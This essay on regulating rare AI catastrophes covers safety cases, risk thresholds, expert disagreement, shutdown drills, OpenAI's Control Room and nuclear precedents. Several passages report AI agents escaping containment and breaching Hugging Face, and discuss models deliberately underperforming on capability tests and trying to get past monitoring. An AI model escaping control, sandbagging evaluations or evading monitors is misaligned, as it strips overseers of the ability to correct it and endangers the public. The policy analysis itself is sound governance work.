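Wisakanto and colleagues start from a system's features, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it has access to. Assessors use a classification of these features to search for hazards, including ones developers do not usually test for. They then trace the causal path from each feature to a harm in society, assign the harm a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

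Assessors estimate the probabilities by judgement, drawing on test results, red-teaming, examination of the model's internals and experience with similar systems, because there are few past catastrophes to count. The method uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, since exact figures would imply false precision. The uncertainty grows quickly as the probabilities are multiplied. If a catastrophe requires three steps and each has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the combined probability lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 could not tell whether the system met it.

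Wisakanto and colleagues have made the workbook available to developers, evaluators and regulators. Its accuracy for rare catastrophes will be very hard to establish, because there is no long record of such events to check the estimates against. The list of causal paths may prove more useful than the total, as it did in WASH-1400.

### How far experts can disagree

Analysts can also model a single scenario using expert judgement. For a biological attack, they might ask specialists how many groups want to carry one out, how many would try, how much an AI model would improve their chances, and how many people would die. They then combine the answers.

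When estimates for several steps are multiplied together, modest disagreements about each step multiply too. Suppose two experts differ by a factor of three on each of four steps, and the same expert gives the higher figure each time. Their final answers differ by a factor of 81, so if one expects 10 deaths a year, the other expects about one every eight years. Nuclear experts' early estimates of how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down differed by far more than a factor of 81, although they understood reactors much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

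A regulator should ask for each expert's estimates and reasons, as well as the average, to see which step the experts disagree about. If they agree about the number of would-be attackers but not about how much an AI model helps a novice, a controlled trial of novices could bring their estimates closer together. Analysts can also ask the experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, although someone who answers these well may still be wrong about an unprecedented event. A risk model built from expert estimates has little value if the developer picks the experts and publishes only the average, since it can choose people who already agree with it.

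### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents in these industries between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that companies could follow every design rule without thoroughly assessing whether their systems were safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because reviewers assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

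Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an AI model available to the public. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In any year, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million |
| Argument | The model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below certain limits |
| Evidence | Capability tests, reports from outside red-teamers, and expert advice on where to set the limits |
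| Scope | The case expires when improvements to the model exceed a stated allowance, such as a year of better tools and prompts |

None of this evidence measures a probability of 1 in 10 million. The tests can show that the model fails at certain tasks, and someone must then judge how unlikely such a model is to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim its argument is sound. But a reviewer can see where the argument relies on judgement, which is much harder when a developer publishes only its test scores.

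A safety case also addresses a weakness of compliance audits like those in Illinois, which a company can pass by running every test it promised. In a safety case, the company must also explain why its framework keeps the risk acceptable. A regulator could check whether the company states what would prove the case wrong and which dangers the case does not cover.

Arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe become less useful as models improve. The developer of a more dangerous model would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted the 2024 sketches to identify uncertainties and open problems, and did not expect them to justify high confidence.

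Critics in other industries say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence about whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A developer could write hundreds of pages that cite every test in its favour, and a regulator with a small staff might approve the case without finding the weak step in its argument.

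### Assurance without understanding the model

A deeper objection is that, in Bloomfield and Rushby's view, nobody can yet understand a trained model the way engineers understand an aircraft. Even a well-written safety case for a model would therefore have a gap for any failure the tests don't cover.

They recommend trusting the AI less and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can understand and verify. Suppose a model controls a valve in a chemical plant. A conventional device could block any setting that would raise the pressure above a safe limit. The safety case could then rely mainly on that device, and the developer would not have to explain how the model chooses its settings.

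This works when engineers can define the unsafe condition. They know the pressure at which a tank bursts, but no simple rule separates a dangerous answer about viruses from a page in a textbook. A filter has to interpret language to tell them apart, so it will probably use AI too and may share the model's weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise a similar problem in guards that need AI to perceive their surroundings. They suggest layering several different kinds of guard, with conventional systems as the last layer.

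Other researchers try to make the model itself trustworthy through training, fine-tuning and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in this work, but say it often lacks a realistic assessment of how much harm a system could do and how much confidence the public needs. A developer can also make an inability argument, which shows that a model lacks a skill without explaining its internal workings. However, the tests must bring out everything the model can do, and a model that deliberately underperforms could defeat them.

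The objection is strongest against a claim that a model will almost never misbehave. It is much weaker against a claim that the network around the model has no internet connection, because an engineer can inspect the network.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

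The Chinese journalist 卜 describes how the review would work in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

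The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and another before release to customers.

OpenAI has also connected the safety cases to its computer systems, so researchers must link each job to an approved case before the job can get output from a model, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). A regulator could easily compare the lists of jobs and cases, but this would show only that a case exists for each job. A company could attach one vague case to hundreds of jobs.

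The dissent reports would be more revealing. A regulator could read a sample and check how often they had led the company to change or cancel a run. If reviewers had approved every case for two years without changes, the review had probably become a formality, though the training teams might have done excellent work. A veto would also hurt the reviewers' own employer. OpenAI's partial answer is to hold the leaders of a training run responsible for its safety case in their performance reviews.

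### Who checks the developer's evidence?

Under the September guidelines, auditors would have enough access to verify the claims in a safety case. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page also lists priorities for independent assessments during training, evaluation and deployment. In June 2026, the company proposed a federal system in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate the most capable models. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom he quotes, supports civilian and mostly unclassified testing because it is less likely to turn into a licensing system. Under this arrangement, however, a developer could still release a model after a damning evaluation unless another law stopped it.

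An outside reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. To do this, reviewers need the raw results, not just a summary, and should be able to repeat some of the tests and add their own. A regulator could check whether the reviewer had this access, who paid for the work, and whether the reviewer was free to publish a disagreement. A review adds very little if it only confirms that the documents exist.

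OpenAI's latest proposal shows why access matters. On 30 November 2026, the company called for industry-wide limits on AI capabilities, under which developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would base common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

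InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity scores because the company calculated them with internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. A regulator would need a test that it could run itself on every company's models before it could use such limits.

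### Testing the response

A developer can find out whether it could stop an escaped agent even if it doesn't know how likely an escape is. It can start a harmless run that behaves like an escape and record when the alarm goes off, when someone decides to act, and when the agent stops.

OpenAI's *Control Room* makes specific claims about its system that a regulator could test. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before a model produces anything for a research job, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. Once someone withdraws permission, the job's own code can keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. OpenAI also designed the system to stop all model output if Control Room goes down, which an inspector could test by switching it off. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent results, or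 said how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

The 35 seconds are a small part of the total response time. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a slow but successful response could take about an hour. That would be fast enough for some incidents but too slow for an agent that can do serious damage in ten minutes. A standard could require the developer to measure in a simulation how quickly its models can cause harm, and to show that it can stop them sooner.

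Drills also avoid much of the statistical problem with rare events, because the developer can cause the emergency whenever it likes. By the rule of three, 300 drills without a failure would support the 1 in 100 figure for the monitoring system in the earlier example. A program could send 300 stop commands in a day. Running 300 full exercises with people would take more than a year at one per working day, so a developer would probably run fewer and make a weaker claim.

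Developers can also replay past incidents with new safeguards in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July break-in, its expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran a similar trial on a small set of cases in which a model designed for long tasks had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

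Replaying a recorded incident is an easier test than a real emergency, because the recorded agents cannot react to the new safeguards and the engineers already know what went wrong. Live trials, in which a capable model tries to get past the monitoring, are a harder test. A regulator could require both and choose some of the scenarios itself.

A drill can easily become a formality if it is announced in advance or ended too early. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's staff acknowledged a real alarm within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A drill that ended when staff acknowledged the alarm would have counted as a success without testing the shutdown.

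Shutdown drills cover only catastrophes that a shutdown can still prevent. For scenarios in which an agent has already copied itself elsewhere or a user already has working instructions for a pathogen, the useful exercise is for the developer to practice warning whoever can still limit the harm, such as health authorities or the police.

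## Should an unlikely catastrophe be excluded, and who should draw the line?

People who want safety standards to cover unlikely catastrophes argue that such events can account for much of the expected harm, that outsiders would bear most of that harm, and that estimates of very small risks are often wrong. Opponents answer that fear distorts judgement about small probabilities, that precautions also do harm, and that nobody can justify the probability estimates for AI. Governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable in other dangerous industries, but most AI developers still decide for themselves.

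### Losses that the developer would not bear

Suppose an AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and could remove that risk with safeguards that cost $50 million a year. If the company is worth $20 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that:

- Expected loss to everyone: $1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion a year
- Expected loss to the owners: $20 billion × 1/1,000 = $20 million a year

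Society gains 20 times what the safeguards cost, but the owners save $30 million a year by leaving them out, even if they estimate the risk correctly. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to be careful if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Small, frequent failures are less of a problem, because the company can pay for each one. The case for a mandatory standard is therefore stronger for the rare, enormous failures that a probability limit would exclude.

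Many of these failures are also irreversible. A regulator can drop an unnecessary safeguard later, but nobody can undo a pandemic or recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded copies. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be reversed and better information is expected, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep the choice open.

Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a model would help doctors save 500 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 250 preventable deaths, which can't be undone if the regulator later learns that the danger was small. Irreversibility is a good reason to wait only if the possible catastrophe outweighs what people lose by waiting.

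### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An estimate of one in a billion looks like an excellent reason to ignore a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the analysis behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The analyst's answer is P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given a sound analysis. The last part of the formula covers the case in which the analysis has a serious flaw. In the example that Ord and colleagues work through, the analyst's answer is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000:

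- If the analysis is sound: 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 = about 1 in a billion
- If it is flawed: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million
- Total: just over 1 in a million

The total is about 1,000 times the analyst's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so a smaller estimate from the analyst would make no practical difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. Using that number instead of one in a billion in the example would lower the total by only 0.1%.

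A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a risk analysis is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake could kill a patient. An analyst can also calculate correctly from a bad model, or build a good model on a mistaken theory. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance of being adequate, the chance that at least one is inadequate is about 3%.

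The least well supported number in the example is the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed, which Ord and colleagues set at 1 in 1,000 as an illustration. If that chance were one in a million, the total risk would be about two in a billion, close to the analyst's answer. The calculation therefore gives a reason to distrust a claim of one in a billion, but it does not establish that the true risk is one in a million.

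Allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the estimate can be too high by at most one in a billion but too low by far more. An ordinary estimate, such as 10%, could just as easily be too high as too low.

A second analysis based on different reasoning greatly reduces the risk that comes from error. If two independent analyses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the part of the risk that comes from error drops from one in a million to one in a billion. Physicists had a second argument for the collider's safety, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the solar system for billions of years and the planets are still here. AI developers have no similar natural record. Two teams that rely on the same capability tests would not be independent, since a model that deliberately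 underperformed could mislead both.

A regulator could reject any claimed probability that is far below the chance that the analysis itself is wrong, unless separate evidence supports the claim.

### Fat tails

A probability limit can also exclude most of the expected harm. Suppose that accidents become five times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold:

| Deaths | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
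|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |
| 1 million | 1 in 12,500 | 80 |
| 10 million | 1 in 62,500 | 160 |

A standard that excluded accidents rarer than 1 in 10,000 would cover the first three rows of the table, which account for 70 expected deaths a year, and leave out the last two, which account for 240. Statisticians say a risk like this has a fat tail. If accidents instead became 100 times rarer at each step, the same standard would leave out only 1% of the expected deaths.

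The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning much further in a 2009 paper on climate change. He argued that limited data can never rule out a fat tail, and he assumed that each further loss matters more as people come closer to having nothing. Under these conditions, the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe has no upper limit, so cost-benefit analysis cannot produce an answer until someone caps the worst possible loss. The choice of cap can then affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

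William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the result holds only under very limited conditions, in which the tail is fat enough and extinction counts as infinitely bad. People who held that view of extinction would give up almost everything to remove the slightest chance of an asteroid destroying the Earth, but nobody does this. Nordhaus also thought societies could learn about the climate and change course before the worst happened.

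The probability limit leaves out 77% of the expected deaths in the table. Nordhaus is right that a regulator can't do much with an infinite number, but every number in the table is finite. For AI, the important question is whether the chance of a disaster falls faster than the death toll rises, and too few disasters have happened for anyone to tell. There is also less hope of changing course with AI than with the climate. Governments have decades to respond to rising temperatures, whereas OpenAI's agents took less than two days to get from their test environment into Hugging Face.

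### Neglected probabilities and harmful precautions

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has argued since the early 2000s that people who are afraid of an outcome tend to ignore how likely it is. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18, much closer to what the probabilities justify.

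A legislator who vividly imagines an engineered pandemic could make the same mistake by demanding identical safeguards whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If the death toll is the same, the less likely risk justifies only one ten-thousandth of the spending.

Sunstein's other objection is that precautions create risks of their own, so a rule of avoiding every serious risk would forbid the precautions too. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, and that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. An AI rule could do similar damage. If a regulator held back a model that is good at finding security flaws, hospitals might go on using vulnerable software for months.

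Both objections are persuasive, but they support weighing an unlikely catastrophe properly rather than excluding it. Excluding it also neglects probability, because it treats one in a million and one in a trillion alike, as zero. The Japanese deaths followed from shutting down a whole source of power, which is much more drastic than requiring each plant to store spare pumps. Sunstein himself accepts a narrow "anti-catastrophe principle" in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. It lets regulators guard against the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities to a catastrophic risk, as long as they also consider the precaution's costs and any new dangers it creates.

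### Estimates that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable cases nor an accepted theory, so they rely on personal judgement.

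A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 in 100 chance to events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Events with either probability almost never happen, so this hundredfold error barely worsens the forecaster's score.

The forecasts also differ. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records gave 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the British Parliament, Rough (2026) describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

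*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers including Roger Boisjoly warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals in its rocket boosters from working. They had no large set of trials to draw on either. NASA launched, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died. The paper argues that decision-makers often have only rough and contested expert judgements, and have to use them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. A regulator who excludes a catastrophe because nobody can estimate its probability is treating that probability as zero.

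The paper also addresses an objection called Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone could stop any project by claiming that it might destroy the world. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of both 3% and 0.38%, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of this kind, so the answer won't persuade them.

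In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient and oppose drastic restrictions that make sense only if the frightening forecasts are right. Someone with that view could still support incident reports and emergency drills, which are useful under almost any forecast. The practical disagreement arises when a regulator wants to block a model's release because of a danger that nobody can measure. The two sides then disagree about whether the developer should have to show that the model is safe or the regulator should have to show that it is dangerous.

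### Small companies and limited attention

A thorough test costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. Three million agent trials might cost $30 million, which is 0.3% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion but more than the entire budget of a start-up that has raised $20 million. If a standard required such tests of everyone, the largest companies would face fewer competitors. A House of Lords committee warned that a few companies might capture regulation and dominate the market, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

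Legislators can reduce this cost by applying the strictest duties only to the most dangerous models. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended lighter requirements for low-risk systems in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Basing exemptions on what a model can do is safer than basing them on company size, because a small company can release a dangerous model, especially if it builds on a powerful one that someone else has published. A public body could also run the most expensive tests itself.

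Attention is harder to divide. Criminals already use AI for fraud and for making images of child abuse, and an inspector who spends a week on a hypothetical takeover can't spend that week on either. The same Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But it also said catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models.

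Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, they found that reading about existential risks made people worry more about those risks but no less about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether an agency would be distracted, since it is harder for an inspector to investigate two problems at once than for a person to worry about both.

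After Three Mile Island, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted a long action plan. In January 1980, its advisory committee complained that the plan's comprehensiveness "serves to dilute the items important to safety", according to the NRC's history of severe-accident decisions. The committee wanted priorities and said it could not judge the plan properly without them.

The committee still wanted the NRC to address meltdowns. A month earlier, it had recommended that every operator study how to control hydrogen and vent the containment through filters if the core melted. The NRC then approved only some of the plan's items for use at reactors. An AI regulator could answer the same complaint by ranking its requirements. A requirement to guard against an unlikely catastrophe could still rank near the top if the catastrophe was severe enough and the precaution was cheap.

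### A limit that tightens with the death toll

One way to draw the line is to tolerate an accident only below a certain frequency, and to lower that frequency as the number of deaths rises. American nuclear regulators do this with two limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four other industries, gives them as one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large release of radioactive material in a million years.

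In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed treating the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity. The HSE based it on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate around the oil and gas installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

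The HSE's figure covers accidents of 50 deaths or more without a stricter limit for larger ones. A regulator could extend it by keeping expected deaths constant, so that an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer. It could also treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones, and require it to be 100 times rarer, as a Dutch guideline for hazardous plants does:

| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency if expected deaths stay constant | Highest yearly frequency if large disasters count for more |
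|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 50,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 billion |

The HSE's limit rules out the highest risks, but an operator below it must still reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. The HSE did not intend the limit as permission to ignore rarer accidents.

To apply the limit to AI, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as a single activity. A chemical plant endangers the people around it, but one model may be used in thousands of hospitals. If the limit applied to each model separately and 20 models all just met it, an accident with at least 50 deaths would happen every 250 years on average. With 500 models, one would happen every ten years.

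The regulator would then need an estimate for each model, and a reliable one may not exist. Under the rule of three, showing directly that the frequency was below one in 5,000 a year would take 15,000 years of operation without such an accident, or 750 years with twenty models running at the same time. An estimate built from several uncertain steps could easily fall on either side of the limit.

Forecasts of larger disasters do not help. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the other forecasters gave about 2.1%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these figures come to about 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600 a year. Both are above the HSE's limit for 50 deaths, although the forecast disaster would kill hundreds of millions of people. The forecasts cover all AI everywhere, while the HSE's limit covers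 one activity, but that difference is small beside the difference in deaths. Anyone who trusts even the lower forecast should conclude that AI is intolerably dangerous by British industrial standards, and anyone who rejects the forecast because that conclusion seems absurd has no number to compare with the limit.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in 2024. A developer would use a limit on risk to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, then make decisions about each model mainly by testing for those capabilities. Uncertain risk estimates would still affect which capabilities count as too dangerous, but nobody would have to produce a new estimate for each model release.

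### Severity triggers and causal paths

A severity trigger avoids probabilities by applying a duty whenever a failure could do more than a stated amount of harm, such as the 50 deaths in American state laws. This is easy to defend for cheap duties, such as writing the scenario down and deciding whom to call, but much harder when a start-up might have to spend millions on a danger that nobody seriously expects.

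A regulator could instead require a credible causal path from the model to the harm, as OpenAI does when it decides which capabilities to track. This requirement deals with Pascal's mugging fairly well, since a stranger who claims that a project will destroy the world has to explain how. It also helps engineers, who can look for a step in the path to block.

Real accidents have happened in ways that nobody had analyzed. Before Three Mile Island, the safety analysis did not cover operators misreading a slow leak for two hours. Someone also has to decide which accidents are "credible," and nuclear regulators used that term for years to set aside accidents that they later had to take seriously.

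The three ways of drawing the line can give different results for the same danger:

| Danger | Frequency limit | Severity trigger | Credible causal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps a novice make a pathogen | Depends on which expert supplies the estimate | Covered | Covered, because biologists can list the steps |
| A model hides a flaw in the AI system that it is helping to build | No usable estimate | Covered if the system could do enough harm | Disputed, because testers can stage the first steps but not the last ones |
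| Agents from several companies interact and disable hospital systems in a way nobody has described | Nobody makes an estimate | Covered only if someone thinks of it | Left out |

None of these rules reliably covers the last danger. A standard could address it by requiring preparation for the result, such as a loss of hospital systems, whatever the cause. American nuclear plants, for example, must prepare for a total loss of alternating-current power.

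### Who decides?

A developer knows its models better than anyone else, and can change a threshold within weeks when it learns something new. But it also keeps the profits if the threshold turns out to be safe, and bears only part of the loss if it doesn't. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies then have to show that they meet it. AI companies mostly define that level themselves, as well as showing that they meet it.

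Behrens and Özcan also note that governments set limits for several industries only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major dam failures, including the Teton Dam's in 1976.

Legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because voters can remove them. They can write a death-toll threshold into a statute, as California, New York and Illinois have done, but they can't revise a technical test every few months. Nuclear regulators divided the work. The NRC's advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals in May 1979, while conceding that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision. The commissioners adopted goals seven years later, in 1986, which would be a very long delay in AI.

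Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a faster arrangement, which ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards* describes as a US standards body under federal oversight. It could be a public-private partnership or an industry regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. The body would write the tests, update them regularly, and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests. Companies would share each frontier model 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier would be exempt.

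A specialist body could keep its tests current much more easily than Congress could. But its choice of pass mark would also determine how much risk the public must accept, and companies would have strong reason to lobby for a low mark. The federal government could reduce this problem by approving the pass mark, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the stockbroker regulator's rules.

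Thirty days is also a short time to look for a rare failure. If the body ran 1,000 agent tasks at a time and each took eight hours, it could finish 90,000 tasks. If none failed, that would show a failure rate below about 1 in 30,000 per task, which could still mean hundreds of failures in ten million uses. At $10 a task, testing one model would cost $900,000. The existing US institute for testing AI receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A test before release would also come too late to prevent an accident during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

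The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Its *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first being that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can't fill that gap because it has no regulatory powers and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their models.

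Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a plan in which ministers would set the limits, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training and testing as well as block a release, so it could act during the period that Hassabis's 30-day review would miss. The committee also says that companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. It heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

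Twelve days after the committee's report came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary hearing that elected governments must shape the future of AI. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Burnham also said AISI believes, but is not certain, that AI could outpace people's ability to control it.

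Ministers would often have to set limits based on evidence of that kind. They could adopt the HSE's figure of one in 5,000, but AISI might be unable to tell them whether a particular model met it, so they would also have to decide what happens when nobody knows. A developer that must prove its model is within the limit may have to hold back a safe model, but if the regulator must prove that the model exceeds the limit, the public bears the risk until the regulator can do so.

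## Should safeguards be added to AI systems already in use?

Regulators discover some dangers only after a product is in use, and then have to decide whether older products must meet new standards. American nuclear regulators can order any change needed to protect the public adequately, but further improvements have to be worth their cost. Japanese regulators set deadlines and shut down reactors that miss them. The EU AI Act exempts many older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly. A developer can quickly change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded.

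### The American backfit rule

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first backfit rule in 1970 because reactor technology was changing rapidly and engineers kept developing better safety features. The agency could order a change at an approved plant if the change would add substantial protection required for public health and safety. The rule included no method for judging whether a change met this standard, and by the end of the decade it had critics on both sides.

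*Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court ruling, recounts two of the complaints. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate Three Mile Island, found that the rule had not forced regulators to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The head of an NRC task force complained in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe. Plant owners also called the rule ineffective, and according to NRC (1998), the agency began revising it in 1983 because of their complaints.

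The 1985 version added a cost test. A backfit had to increase protection substantially, and the increase had to justify the cost. NRC staff had to consider nine factors, including the cost of shutting the plant during the work and the chance that a more complicated plant would be less safe.

The NRC did not apply the cost test to changes needed to prevent "undue risk" to the public. But in explaining the rule, it said the test did apply when it changed its view of what counted as undue risk. The NRC could therefore enforce its existing minimum at any cost, but if new knowledge showed that the minimum was too low, which is when a back-fit matters most, the agency had to weigh the cost before raising it.

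The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in court that the NRC could never consider costs. The judges disagreed, but they still struck down the rule. They read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the NRC to ensure adequate protection whatever the cost, and allowing it to demand more. The NRC can consider costs only when deciding on the additional protection. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court found the new version valid on its face in July 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). Under the current rule, the NRC can also redefine adequate protection without a cost test.

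### What the cost test does to a rare accident

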